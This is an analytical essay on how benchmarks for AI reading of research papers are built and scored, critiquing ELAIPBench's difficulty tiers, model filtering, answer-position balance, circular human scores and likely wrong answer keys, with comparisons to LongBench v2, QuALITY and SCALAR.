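*IntrAgent* (2026), by Ma, Rao and colleagues, includes both special options in every item of its benchmark, IntraBench. The benchmark has 63 questions and 25 papers from five fields. Each question is asked about five papers, which makes 315 items. Each item has six options, and either special option can be the correct answer. The system under test writes a short answer without access to the options, and GPT-4.1 matches that answer to the closest one. If no option matches well enough, GPT-4.1 assigns "None of the above".

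Scoring answers that match no option as "None of the above" creates a problem when that is also the correct answer. Suppose the paper does not give the wavelength. A system that reports this gets credit, but so does one that makes up a value outside the listed options. Ma and colleagues want to test whether systems report that information is missing, and on these items the scoring can't distinguish a correct report from a fabricated value. A system that replied to every question with irrelevant text would score the share of questions whose correct answer is "None of the above". A separate label for answers that match no option would solve this.

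The matching seems fairly reliable. On the 65 physics items, GPT-4.1's judgments of whether an answer was correct agreed with those of human experts in all 65 cases for Ma and colleagues' system, and in 61 for a simpler retrieval system.

### Where the correct answers are

Answer-position balance is how evenly a test spreads its correct answers over the option letters. Position bias is a model's tendency to prefer an option because of its letter or place. Imbalance and bias can each occur without the other, and they distort a score most when they occur together.

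*LongBench v2* (2024), by Bai, Tu and colleagues, contains 503 four-option questions about long documents, including research papers. The correct answer is A in about 19% of them, B in 25%, C in 30% and D in 26%. Bai and colleagues call this distribution relatively even and compare their results with a guessing baseline of 25%, but a program that always answered C would score about 30%. Five of the 17 models they tested scored less than that when given the documents and asked to answer directly.

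The effect on a more capable model depends on its habits. Suppose it knows the answer to a share k of the questions and otherwise picks letters according to a fixed preference. If p is the share of correct answers at each letter and q is the share of its guesses that go to that letter, then

score = k + (1 − k)(p_A q_A + p_B q_B + p_C q_C + p_D q_D).

A model that can answer 20% of the questions and picks C on the rest would score 44% on LongBench v2. If it picked A instead, it would score 35%. On a balanced test, where each letter is correct 25% of the time, it would score 40% with either letter. Balancing does not correct for a stronger bias, in which the model picks one letter even on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

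ELAIPBench's correct options are spread almost evenly across the letters, with a gap of only 27 out of 843 between A and D. But in a multi-answer test, some combinations of letters can still be correct more often than others. For example, if the correct answers were A and B for half the questions and C and D for the other half, each letter would have a quarter of the correct answers, but a program that always answered "A and B" would score 50%. It would score 17% if the correct answers were spread evenly over the six possible pairs.

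Letter shares can also hide how many options are correct. Each letter's share is 25% whether the keys are spread evenly over the six pairs or over the four triples, but a guesser who noticed the set size would score 17% with pairs and 25% with triples. A multi-answer benchmark should therefore report how often each complete set is the key. For ELAIPBench, that means counting the six pairs and four triples as well as the four letters.

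Both people and language models can place correct answers unevenly when they write questions. Random placement would rarely produce as few correct answers at A and as many at C as LongBench v2 has, so its question writers probably favoured the later positions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that most of the models tested tended to put the correct answer at A in mathematics questions, and that larger models were not reliably better. Shuffling the options after the question is written removes either bias.

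### How strongly models prefer a position

The standard test for position bias is to move the correct answer and see whether accuracy changes. Chujie Zheng and colleagues used this method in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024), as Ok, Park and Lee recount in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026). Zheng's group attributed much of the effect to a preference for particular letters, with a smaller and less regular contribution from the place in the list. The two look identical when A always comes first, so separating them requires changing the order of the letters as well, for example by listing option C before option A. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes the direction of the bias as still disputed.

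Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with newer models. They used MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, and ran it once with every correct answer at A, once with every correct answer at B, and so on. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letter, in points:

| Model | Answering with a letter only | Reasoning step by step first |
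|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but this pattern was weak when models answered with only a letter, and Qwen3-235B had a bigger gap than Qwen3-8B. Reasoning had a more consistent effect, reducing the gap for six of the eight models tested. The remaining bias depended on the wording and language of the prompt. With five solved examples before each question, the gap for the smallest model grew to 56.9 points. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on the Chinese version of the questions, even with step-by-step reasoning.

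These results matter for ELAIPBench because its direct-answer models had to give only the chosen letters, the condition in which the gap was usually larger. They don't measure the bias on ELAIPBench itself. MMLU questions are short, come without a paper and have only one correct answer, and the experiment doesn't show how a model biased towards A behaves when it has to choose two or three options.

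### Asking again in a different order

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask each question several times with the options rotated. The text at A moves to B, then to C, then to D, and the answer key changes to match. A model that can answer the question should choose the same text each time, while one that always picks A will choose a different text in every round.

Ok and colleagues did this with 41 models whose weights are publicly available, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They showed that the rotation separates two aspects of bias. If a model always chooses the same text, its answers land once on each letter and add no unevenness. Only the questions on which its answer changes can make some letters more popular than others. This gives an exact identity,

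unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of the changing answers,

where the flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen text changes at least once, and unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. If 40% of a model's answers change and all of those go to A, the unevenness is 0.40 × 0.433 = 0.173. A model that changes its answer on 80% of questions, with a preference for A that is half as strong, has exactly the same figure. A benchmark that reports only the overall unevenness cannot distinguish them, although the second model is much less consistent.

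The two aspects respond to different corrections. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, estimates a model's general preference for each letter from a small sample of questions and divides it out of the model's probabilities. Another method is to ask the model each question with the options in their original order and in reverse, then multiply the two probabilities for each option's text. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference for A over D but not a preference for A and D over B and C.

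| Method | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter | Change in accuracy | Change in consistently wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | none | none |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Original and reversed order | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then both orders | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged, while combining the two orders reduced it by about 40%. But the last column shows that many of the newly stable answers were wrong. Giving the same answer in every order therefore doesn't show that a model understood the paper, since it may have chosen the same attractive distractor each time.

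PriDe also needs the model's probability for each letter, which companies often do not provide for models offered over the internet. *GYROval* concludes that reordering is the only workable remedy when a tester receives only text. For ELAIPBench, four rotations would mean 1,612 questions per model instead of 403, each with a full paper to process. Dai and colleagues asked every question three times and averaged the results, but that only reduces random variation. If the options stay in the same order, a preference for a letter affects all three runs alike.

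Rotation also requires options that make sense in any position. "All of the above" does not, because one rotation would make it option A, with nothing above it. The tester has to keep it last, where its letter never changes, or reword it as, for example, "All of the other options are correct".

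## How questions are sorted into easy and hard

Benchmark makers may call a question difficult because people get it wrong or take a long time over it, because models get it wrong, or because its content demands more steps, such as combining passages from several sections. ELAIPBench sorts questions into easy, moderate and hard tiers by how one person fared with each. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a test on long documents, uses four levels from "Easy" to "Extreme", based on how models perform. SCALAR, a test on citations, instead makes questions harder by changing what they contain.

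### Questions on which the senses disagree

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared what is hard for models with what people had labelled as hard. They collected the published results of thousands of models, estimated from them how difficult each question was, and sorted the questions of each test into ten groups of equal size. Some questions landed at opposite ends of the two scales:

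| Question, in simplified form | Level according to people | Level according to models |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a rolling ball if a force pushes it in the direction it is moving? | Third grade | Hardest tenth |
| How many voters must a pollster sample for a 2.5% margin of error at 95% confidence? | High school | Hardest tenth |
| What type of enzyme moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another? | College | Easiest tenth |
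| What is distinctive about a certain way of depositing thin films? | Postgraduate | Easiest tenth |

Some of these mismatches have a likely explanation. The polling formula gives 1,536.64 voters, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so a model that rounds down gets the question wrong. The thin-film technique is called High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering, and one option mentions "short, intense plasma pulses", so a reader can get the answer from the name.

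The number of reasoning steps is also an unreliable guide to how hard a question is for models. Kordi and colleagues found that its correlation with difficulty was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. However, they used only the hardest of MATH's five levels, which leaves less variation in difficulty for the number of steps to explain.

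Most of these human labels, such as school grade, record how hard somebody expected a question to be. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, compared models with people's actual answers. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were right and 17.8% of those for which all three were wrong, so puzzles that were hard for people tended to be hard for the model too. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that no one got right, and the researchers found no single reason why.

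Reading a question does not reveal its difficulty either. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), language models tried to predict the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. All the models struggled to recognise the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate how hard questions were for the people who had taken the test.

People and models also face different obstacles with research papers. An average ELAIPBench paper has about 11,000 words, which takes about 45 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a person may need a long time to find the answer to a one-step question. A model receives the whole text at once but can still fail a simple question, as three small models did with the table lookup about the OPT models.

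### How ELAIPBench was built

Dai and colleagues recruited 20 people: a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and 18 others who were studying for a master's degree or doctorate or had finished a master's. All had published at least one paper. Ten wrote questions, four checked the evidence and six checked the answers, and they worked anonymously so that they could not collude over payments. Each question went through four stages:

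1. **Writing.** A question writer uploaded a paper they knew well, avoiding famous papers that models might have memorised. They wrote the question and options, marked the key and copied out the supporting evidence. The base payment was 30 yuan per question, or about $4.
2. **Model filter.** The writer gave the paper and question to GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4-Flash. If any of the three answered correctly, the writer had to make the question harder. At first, 67% of the questions failed this test.
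3. **Evidence check.** An evidence verifier tried to answer from the excerpts. If the answer matched the key, the writer and the verifier each received a bonus of 30 yuan. If it did not, both lost the bonus, and the writer had to revise the question and take it through the model filter again. At first, 38% failed.
4. **Answer check.** An answer verifier received the paper, question and options, but no evidence, while a timer ran. The result set the question's tier and another round of bonuses.

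| Verifier's answer | Tier | Questions | Share | Writer's bonus | Verifier's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct within 20 minutes | Easy | 85 | 21.1% | none | 30 yuan |
| Correct but slower | Moderate | 109 | 27.0% | 30 yuan | none |
| Wrong | Hard | 209 | 51.9% | 60 yuan | none |

The whole project took six months and cost about 50,000 yuan, or roughly $17 per finished question.

The bonuses encouraged writers to produce questions that verifiers would get wrong, but a writer earned the same 60 yuan whether the question required deep reading, was ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. The evidence check was the main protection against flawed questions, but it was looser than the description suggests. The instructions allowed verifiers to use the paper's content as well as the excerpts, and the platform displayed the whole paper.

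The time limit may also have put some questions in the hard tier by leading answer verifiers to give up on them. After 20 minutes, a verifier could no longer earn a bonus, even with a correct answer. Verifiers were told that a wrong answer would be penalized more than a late one, but they still had less to gain from persisting.

### What a model filter selects

The second stage is a form of adversarial filtering, in which benchmark makers keep only the questions that chosen models get wrong. This takes little work and can remove most of the questions. For *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test that combines text and images, researchers ran 68,214 exam questions through four models in turn and removed those each model answered correctly. This left 3,466 questions, about 5%.

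A question can pass such a filter because it is hard, because the models missed it by chance or because its answer key is wrong. Chance matters more when writers can revise a rejected question and try again. Dai and colleagues mention no limit on revisions. If every version of a question had the same one-in-three chance of passing, about 70% of questions would pass within three attempts without becoming any harder.

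Filtering out questions that models answer correctly raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) looks for errors where strong models disagree with the answer key, because such models are expected to reject wrong answers often. A filter that keeps the questions models are marked wrong on will therefore keep many of those errors. If 1% of KMMMU's original keys had been wrong, or about 680, and none of the four models had chosen the wrongly keyed option, all 680 questions would have passed the filter and made up a fifth of the final test. KMMMU's makers took their keys from the source exams and had people verify the questions separately, because they did not regard the filter as evidence that a question was valid.

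Questions that are hard for one model may also not be hard for another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an experiment with 11,990 judicial examination questions. The researchers removed those that one model could answer from the options alone, which left 8,128. When given only the options for the remaining questions, that model scored 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. This filter targeted guessable options, whereas ELAIPBench's targeted questions that models could answer with the paper, but both depend on the weaknesses of particular models. ELAIPBench's three filtering models were small even when the benchmark came out, so their failures are weak evidence of what stronger models will find hard.

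### LongBench v2, the forerunner

Bai and colleagues used a similar procedure in 2024 for LongBench v2, the test on long documents mentioned earlier. They hired 97 people to write questions and chose 24 of them to review the questions of others. Several details differ from ELAIPBench:

| | LongBench v2 | ELAIPBench |
|---|---|---|
| The model filter rejects a question if | all three models answer correctly | any of the three models answers correctly |
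| A person rejects it as too easy if | they answer correctly within 3 minutes | no such rule |
| Time limit | after 15 minutes, the reviewer may say "I don't know" | after 20 minutes, the verifier loses the bonus |
| After answering, the person | sees the key and evidence and judges whether the key is right | has no such task |
| Payment for the person answering | 25 yuan, whatever the result | bonus for a quick correct answer |
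| Extra payment for a hard question | 50 yuan | 60 yuan |

ELAIPBench's model filter is much stricter than LongBench v2's. If each model had a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others, LongBench v2's rule would reject 6% of questions and ELAIPBench's would reject 78%.

LongBench v2 also has a better safeguard against wrong answer keys. A reviewer who disagreed with the key then looked at the evidence and could reject the question. Reviewers rejected 4% of submissions because the keyed answer was wrong, 4% because the question was unsuitable and 7% because it was too easy. In ELAIPBench, a question went into the hard tier if a verifier disagreed with the key, and its writer earned twice the moderate-tier bonus.

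As a final check, Bai and colleagues themselves reviewed 70 of the 503 questions and found 68 completely correct. They estimate an error rate of about 3%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

LongBench v2 has 94 questions on academic texts, which include textbooks as well as papers. The results for its reviewers show that even accuracy and speed, the two signs of difficulty for people, can disagree:

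| Academic questions | Number | Median length | Human accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one document | 44 | 14,000 words | 50% | 7.3 minutes |
| On several documents | 50 | 27,000 words | 22% | 6.1 minutes |

Reviewers were much less accurate on the questions about several documents, scoring slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. They also spent less time on these questions, so sorting by time would class them as easier. Perhaps the reviewers settled on a wrong answer after reading only part of the material.

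Bai and colleagues call a question hard if at least two of the three models failed it and the reviewer could not solve it within 10 minutes. All others count as easy. This gives 311 hard questions and 192 easy ones.

### Readers with 45 seconds

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), an older benchmark, uses several people's answers to each question rather than one person's. It contains 6,737 four-option questions about short stories and magazine articles averaging about 5,000 tokens. For each question, five people saw the options first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. Another three or five people read the whole text without a time limit.

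A question was hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong but the unhurried readers agreed on the correct answer. Almost exactly half of the questions were hard. Writers received a bonus only for these, so they gained nothing by writing questions that confused everyone. The process cost $9.10 per question, about half as much as for ELAIPBench, but the texts were shorter and the readers did not have to be specialists.

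The 45-second limit was based on the reasoning that if a person can find the answer with a quick search, a model probably can too. But questions that can't be answered with a quick search don't necessarily require much more of the text. The unhurried readers judged that they needed at least a third of the text for 26.1% of the hard questions, only slightly more than the 21.7% for the easy ones.

Pang and colleagues considered filtering out questions that models could answer, but decided against it. Models at the time did so badly that the writers would have learned little from their failures, and a test built around particular models' weaknesses might have been less useful for comparing others. The questions that were hard for people were also harder for models. The best model scored 55.4% on all questions and 46.7% on the hard ones.

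### Difficulty built into the question

In *SCALAR*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) set the difficulty of a question before anyone has tried to answer it. They hide one citation in a paper accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the model has to decide which of four papers was cited there. All four come from the paper's reference list. The hidden citation is the answer key, so no annotator has to write one.

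The levels differ in how the surrounding sentence refers to the cited work, how similar the wrong options are and how much of each candidate paper the model sees. The accuracies are for papers from ICLR 2025:

| Level | Sentence with the hidden citation | Wrong options | Text of the four papers | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high effort | Two doctoral students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Names the method or dataset | Random | Whole paper | 95% | 99% | 100% and 100% |
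| Medium | Describes it without naming it | Random | Whole paper | 72% | 95% | 90% and 80% |
| Hard | Describes it without naming it | Cited in the same section | No title, abstract, introduction or conclusion | 50% | 92% | 90% and 80% |

Because the levels do not depend on whether anyone fails the questions, Wang and colleagues can apply them to new papers each year. The levels work as intended for GPT-4o, but the two students found the medium and hard questions equally difficult. Each student answered only ten questions per level. On papers from the previous year, GPT-5-mini at medium effort scored 85% on medium questions and 90% on hard ones, though with 100 questions per level, this reversal could be due to chance.

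The hard level also combines changes that may work against each other. Removing titles and abstracts takes away useful clues, but it also shortens the text. In a test with 50 questions, removing them lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 52% to 44% and raised a small Qwen model's from 22% to 28%. These are differences of only four and three questions, but they fit Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the smaller model had been struggling with the input's length.

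### Human scores that repeat the tier counts

Dai and colleagues report a human accuracy of 48.14% on ELAIPBench, compared with 39.95% for the best model. The human answers came from the answer verifiers, whose results also set the tiers. A question is easy or moderate if its verifier answered correctly and hard if not, so the human score has to be

(85 + 109) / 403 = 48.14%.

By the same rule, human accuracy is 100% on easy and moderate questions and 0% on hard ones. Dai and colleagues list these figures beside the models' scores and observe that no model exceeds human performance on easy or moderate questions, though none could, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

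The overall figure measures how often one verifier's answer matched the key, but it adds no evidence about difficulty beyond the tier counts. Dai and colleagues also describe it as accuracy "within 20 minutes", which contradicts their own rule. Only the 85 easy questions received a correct answer within that time, and the other 109 correct answers took longer, so accuracy within 20 minutes should be 21.1%.

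The comparison between people and models is also uneven. The filter removed questions that small models could answer, but no stage removed questions because a person could answer them. This lowers the scores of models that resemble the three in the filter, but not the human score. An 8-point gap between people and the best model could partly reflect this filtering.

LongBench v2's human results have the same problem. Reviewers scored 53.7% overall, 100% on easy questions and 25.1% on hard ones. Since a question that a reviewer solved within 10 minutes cannot be hard, the 78 hard questions they solved must have taken them longer. The 100% is more surprising because, under the rule as written, a question also counts as easy if two models solved it and the reviewer failed. There should be some of these, since even three models guessing at random would get exactly two right on 14% of four-option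 questions, or about 33 of the 233 that the reviewers did not solve. A score of 100% means there were none, so the reviewers' results alone probably decided the levels. The reviewers' overall score is also lower than it would have been without the 3-minute rule, which removed the questions they found easiest.

Pang and colleagues avoided circularity in QuALITY's human score by recruiting new readers who had not seen the texts. Three of them answered each of 367 questions, and their majority answer was correct on 97.0% of the easy questions, 89.1% of the hard ones and 93.5% overall. A majority answer is usually more accurate than an individual reader's. If the three readers made errors independently, each would need to be only about 85% accurate for the majority to reach 93.5%.

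### What one verifier cannot establish

A wrong answer from a single verifier doesn't establish that a question is hard, because the verifier may be tired or unfamiliar with the topic, or the answer key may be wrong. If all 403 ELAIPBench questions were equally difficult and every verifier had a 48% chance of answering any of them correctly, about 48% would be classed as easy or moderate and 52% as hard, which matches the actual split. The tier counts alone therefore don't show that the questions differ in difficulty. The models' near-zero scores on the hard tier show that the tiers differ in some respect, but wrong answer keys could also produce that pattern.

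Using more verifiers would reduce the role of luck. If a typical reader has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, a single verifier will label it hard 20% of the time. A majority of five independent readers, as in QuALITY, would label it hard only 6% of the time.

No two verifiers answered the same question, so the results also cannot separate a verifier's skill from the difficulty of the questions they received. Each answered about 67 questions if the six shared the work equally. If one solved 60% and another 40%, the first may be the better reader or may have received easier questions. Comparisons between topics are uncertain for the same reason if specialists handled the papers in their own field.

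### Estimating difficulty from many respondents

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people or models together. In the simplest version, each respondent has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A respondent whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if the ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of right and wrong answers.

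The method corrects for who answered each question. Suppose a strong group with θ = 1 and a weak group with θ = −1 each answer a different question, and 60% of each group get it right. The failure rates are the same, but the estimated difficulties are 0.6 for the strong group's question and −1.4 for the weak group's. We can tell that one group is stronger only if both groups answer some of the same questions, but ELAIPBench's verifiers had no questions in common. If everyone answers every question, this simple version ranks the questions in the same order as their failure rates and only changes the distances between them.

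Those distances are useful for judging a whole benchmark. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks, they used 12 models of very different sizes, with up to 32 attempts at each question. They placed the questions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far, on average, they would have to move to be evenly spread. In 10 benchmarks, this distance was at least 0.1.

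An uneven spread of difficulty can change the result of a comparison between models. Two models that differ only on hard questions will look alike on a test made mostly of easy ones. If a benchmark has no questions in some range of difficulty, a model can improve in that range without its score changing. Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread only when nothing is known about which difficulties matter.

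#### Telling a hard question from a wrong key

More elaborate versions of the method can help to find errors in the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a formula with three more numbers for each question:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

Here c is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, about 25% if it guesses among four options. The ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key, and a describes how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. On a hard question with a correct key, stronger models match the key more often, and d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models tend to match it less often than weaker ones.

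Land and Bikel fitted a statistical model to each question twice, once with the parameter d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if 0 explained the answers better. They applied this method to 114 language models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of those with a clear best answer had the wrong answer in the answer key.

That percentage depends on GPT-5.4, which decided whether a key was wrong by combining the judgments of several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake, the method will flag a correct key and the judges will confirm the error. A simpler test provides much of the benefit: ranking questions by how many of the ten best models gave a different answer from the key achieved 91.5% instead of 95%. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses patterns in models' answers more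 cautiously, to choose questions for experts to inspect. This process found wrong keys, ambiguous wording and marking errors, such as a program that accepted "4" but not "4.00".

#### How many respondents are enough

The quality of the estimates depends on the set of respondents. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that asking the same model again reduces random noise but does not add an independent respondent. Closely related models add little for the same reason, so Land and Bikel left out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar. If all the respondents are models, the estimates measure difficulty for models, which Kordi and colleagues found to be only weakly related to people's difficulty labels.

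Dai and colleagues tested 14 models on ELAIPBench, slightly more than the 12 that Sun and colleagues found sufficient for stable estimates. But Sun and colleagues chose models with a wide range of ability, while 10 of the 14 ELAIPBench models scored between 35% and 40%. Models of such similar ability provide little information about which questions become solvable as ability rises.

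## What the ELAIPBench scores show

Dai and colleagues tested models on ELAIPBench in 21 configurations. Seven models answered directly and then answered again with "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt. The other seven configurations used reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

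| Model | Method | Overall | Easy (of 85) | Moderate (of 109) | Hard (of 209) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 39.95% | 73 | 86 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 38.71% | 73 | 81 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct | 38.71% | 68 | 87 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Direct | 37.72% | 70 | 82 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 37.47% | 68 | 82 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Direct | 36.23% | 66 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct | 35.48% | 59 | 84 | 0 |
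| Qwen3-8B | Step by step | 35.98% | 62 | 83 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Step by step | 35.24% | 73 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Step by step | 32.75% | 70 | 62 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Step by step | 31.76% | 66 | 62 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Step by step | 29.78% | 72 | 46 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Step by step | 25.81% | 68 | 35 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 25.31% | 67 | 34 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning model | 38.46% | 73 | 80 | 2 |
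| GPT-5 thinking | Reasoning model | 37.22% | 71 | 77 | 2 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning model | 35.48% | 67 | 74 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 25.81% | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning model | 19.35% | 51 | 26 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning model | 19.35% | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning model | 9.68% | 27 | 12 | 0 |

ELAIPBench's hard tier consists of the questions that a human verifier failed. DeepSeek-V3 solved 2 of these 209 questions (1%) and 159 of the 194 that a verifier solved (82%), for an overall accuracy of 39.95%.

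The split is just as sharp for Qwen3-8B, a small model, which answered 143 of the 194 questions and none of the 209 hard ones correctly when answering directly. No configuration solved more than two hard questions. Together, the 21 configurations gave only 22 correct answers in the hard tier, so at least 187 of the 209 questions were never answered correctly. About three quarters of the papers have at least one of these questions, so they are not confined to a few badly annotated papers.

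### Errors in the published table

Some of the published figures contradict one another. GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting scores 25.31% overall, but only 12.50% on single-answer questions and 22.54% on multi-answer ones, and an average cannot be higher than both of its parts. Its scores by tier and by field each add up to 102 correct answers, which matches 25.31%, while its scores by question format add up to 82. For Qwen3-235B, the scores by tier add up to 75 correct answers instead of 78, and for Qwen3-32B answering directly, they add up to one correct answer too many.

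The percentages for natural language processing are consistent with a total of 205 questions, but the benchmark has 220 in that field. This makes every score in the column too high. For example, DeepSeek-V3's score should be 41.82% instead of 44.88%, and the human score should be 48.64% instead of 52.20%.

Dai and colleagues describe the scores as means of three runs, yet every percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions. If the runs had differed, most of the means would include a third or two thirds of a question, so the figures may come from a single run. None of these problems changes DeepSeek-V3's result or the near-zero scores on hard questions.

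### A score far below chance

Verifiers solved 50 of the 88 single-answer questions and 144 of the 315 multi-answer ones. That leaves 38 single-answer and 171 multi-answer questions in the hard tier. Random guessing succeeds on 25% of the former and 10% of the latter, so it should produce

38 × 0.25 + 171 × 0.10 = 26.6

correct answers. The probability of getting none is 0.75³⁸ × 0.9¹⁷¹, or about 2.7 in ten trillion. Exactly one correct answer is 31.7 times as likely as none, and exactly two are 498 times as likely. The probability of two or fewer is therefore about 1.4 in ten billion.

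Random guessing would have scored higher, so the models must have tended to pick answers marked wrong in the answer key. Missing answers would also score zero, but the same models answered most of the other questions correctly in the same format.

Hard questions don't have this effect on LongBench v2. When Bai and colleagues gave models its 311 hard questions, the same version of GPT-4o scored 45.6% answering directly, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 52.1%. Most of the other models scored between 25% and 43%. Human reviewers had solved 78 of these questions, though slowly. Even if both models solved all 78, GPT-4o also solved at least 27% of the 233 questions that the reviewers failed, and o1-preview at least 36%. On ELAIPBench, GPT-4o solved 1 of the 209 questions that the verifiers failed.

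### Why models might fail the hard questions

Well-written wrong options can push scores below chance. If a wrong option repeats the paper's wording and the correct one paraphrases it, a reader who matches words will always choose wrongly, and models trained on similar text may share this habit. But wrong options vary in quality. If many of them had misled only half of the models, the typical model would have solved far more than two hard questions.

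All-or-nothing scoring can also produce very low scores. On *TCMQA* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine, the best model scored 79.51% on single-answer questions and 54.99% on multi-answer ones. Models that scored below 55% overall often scored below 10% on multi-answer questions. But the format does not explain the models' low scores on ELAIPBench, where Qwen3-8B solved 122 (85%) of the 144 multi-answer questions that a verifier had solved and none of the other 171.

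The model filter cannot explain the gap between tiers either, because easy and moderate questions both passed it. Three small models had failed every question in the benchmark, yet Qwen3-8B, another small model, could solve 74% of those that a verifier solved. Evidently, the three models' failure on these questions did not mean that other models would fail too.

Ambiguous wording would usually lead to higher scores than those in the hard tier. If a question has two defensible answers and the answer key lists one of them, some models will choose it. Ambiguity would push scores near zero only if almost nobody shared the interpretation behind the keyed answer, and such questions are hard to distinguish from ones with a wrong key.

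#### Wrong keys

Wrong answer keys would better explain the below-chance scores. A reader who understands the paper will always fail a question whose key is wrong, so a more capable model gains no advantage. ELAIPBench's bonuses also did nothing to discourage wrong keys in the hard tier, and at least one published key, for the Astute RAG question, looks wrong.

This explanation requires many wrong keys. Even if models could only guess on every hard question with a correct key, about 16 such questions would be enough to produce two correct answers. The other 193 hard questions, 48% of the whole benchmark, would need wrong keys. Yet every key had passed the evidence check. Because the writers chose the excerpts, some evidence verifiers may have repeated the writers' mistakes, but it is hard to believe that this happened 193 times.

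#### The missing human mistakes

Scattered wrong keys would leave a further puzzle unsolved. People sometimes miss questions they could have answered, and those questions should have ended up in the hard tier with correct keys. For *OmniVCBench* (2026), a test on figures from cell-biology papers, three annotators with doctoral-level training took the same 300 questions. They scored 55.3%, 71.3% and 74.7%, so the lowest scorer must have missed questions that a colleague could answer, although 17 missing answers explain part of the lowest score.

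DeepSeek-V3 solved 82% of the questions that ELAIPBench's verifiers solved, but only two questions in the hard tier. If the verifiers had missed one in ten of the questions within their ability, the hard tier would contain about 22 such questions, and DeepSeek-V3 should have solved about 18 of them at the same 82% rate. At that rate, its two correct answers mean the verifiers can have missed only about one such question in a hundred, which would be remarkable for people reading long papers under time pressure.

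Something more systematic may have separated the tiers. For example, the annotation platform might have stored the wrong answers for questions that verifiers failed, or a later round of selection might have removed hard questions that models could solve. These are guesses, but either would explain why human and model failures coincide almost perfectly. Such selection would also make the models seem worse at reading the papers than they are.

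### Wrong keys in other filtered tests

Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, also excluded questions that leading models could answer. In 2025 FutureHouse audited its text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points, had answers that conflicted with the published literature. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The benchmark's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the test and released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

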